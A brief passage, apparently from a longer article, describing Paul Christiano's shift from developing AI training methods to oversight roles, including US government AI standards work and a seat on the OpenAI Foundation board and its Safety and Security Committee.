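Christiano has moved in the same direction, from building training methods to overseeing the companies that use them. He worked on AI standards for the US government, then joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practices throughout OpenAI.
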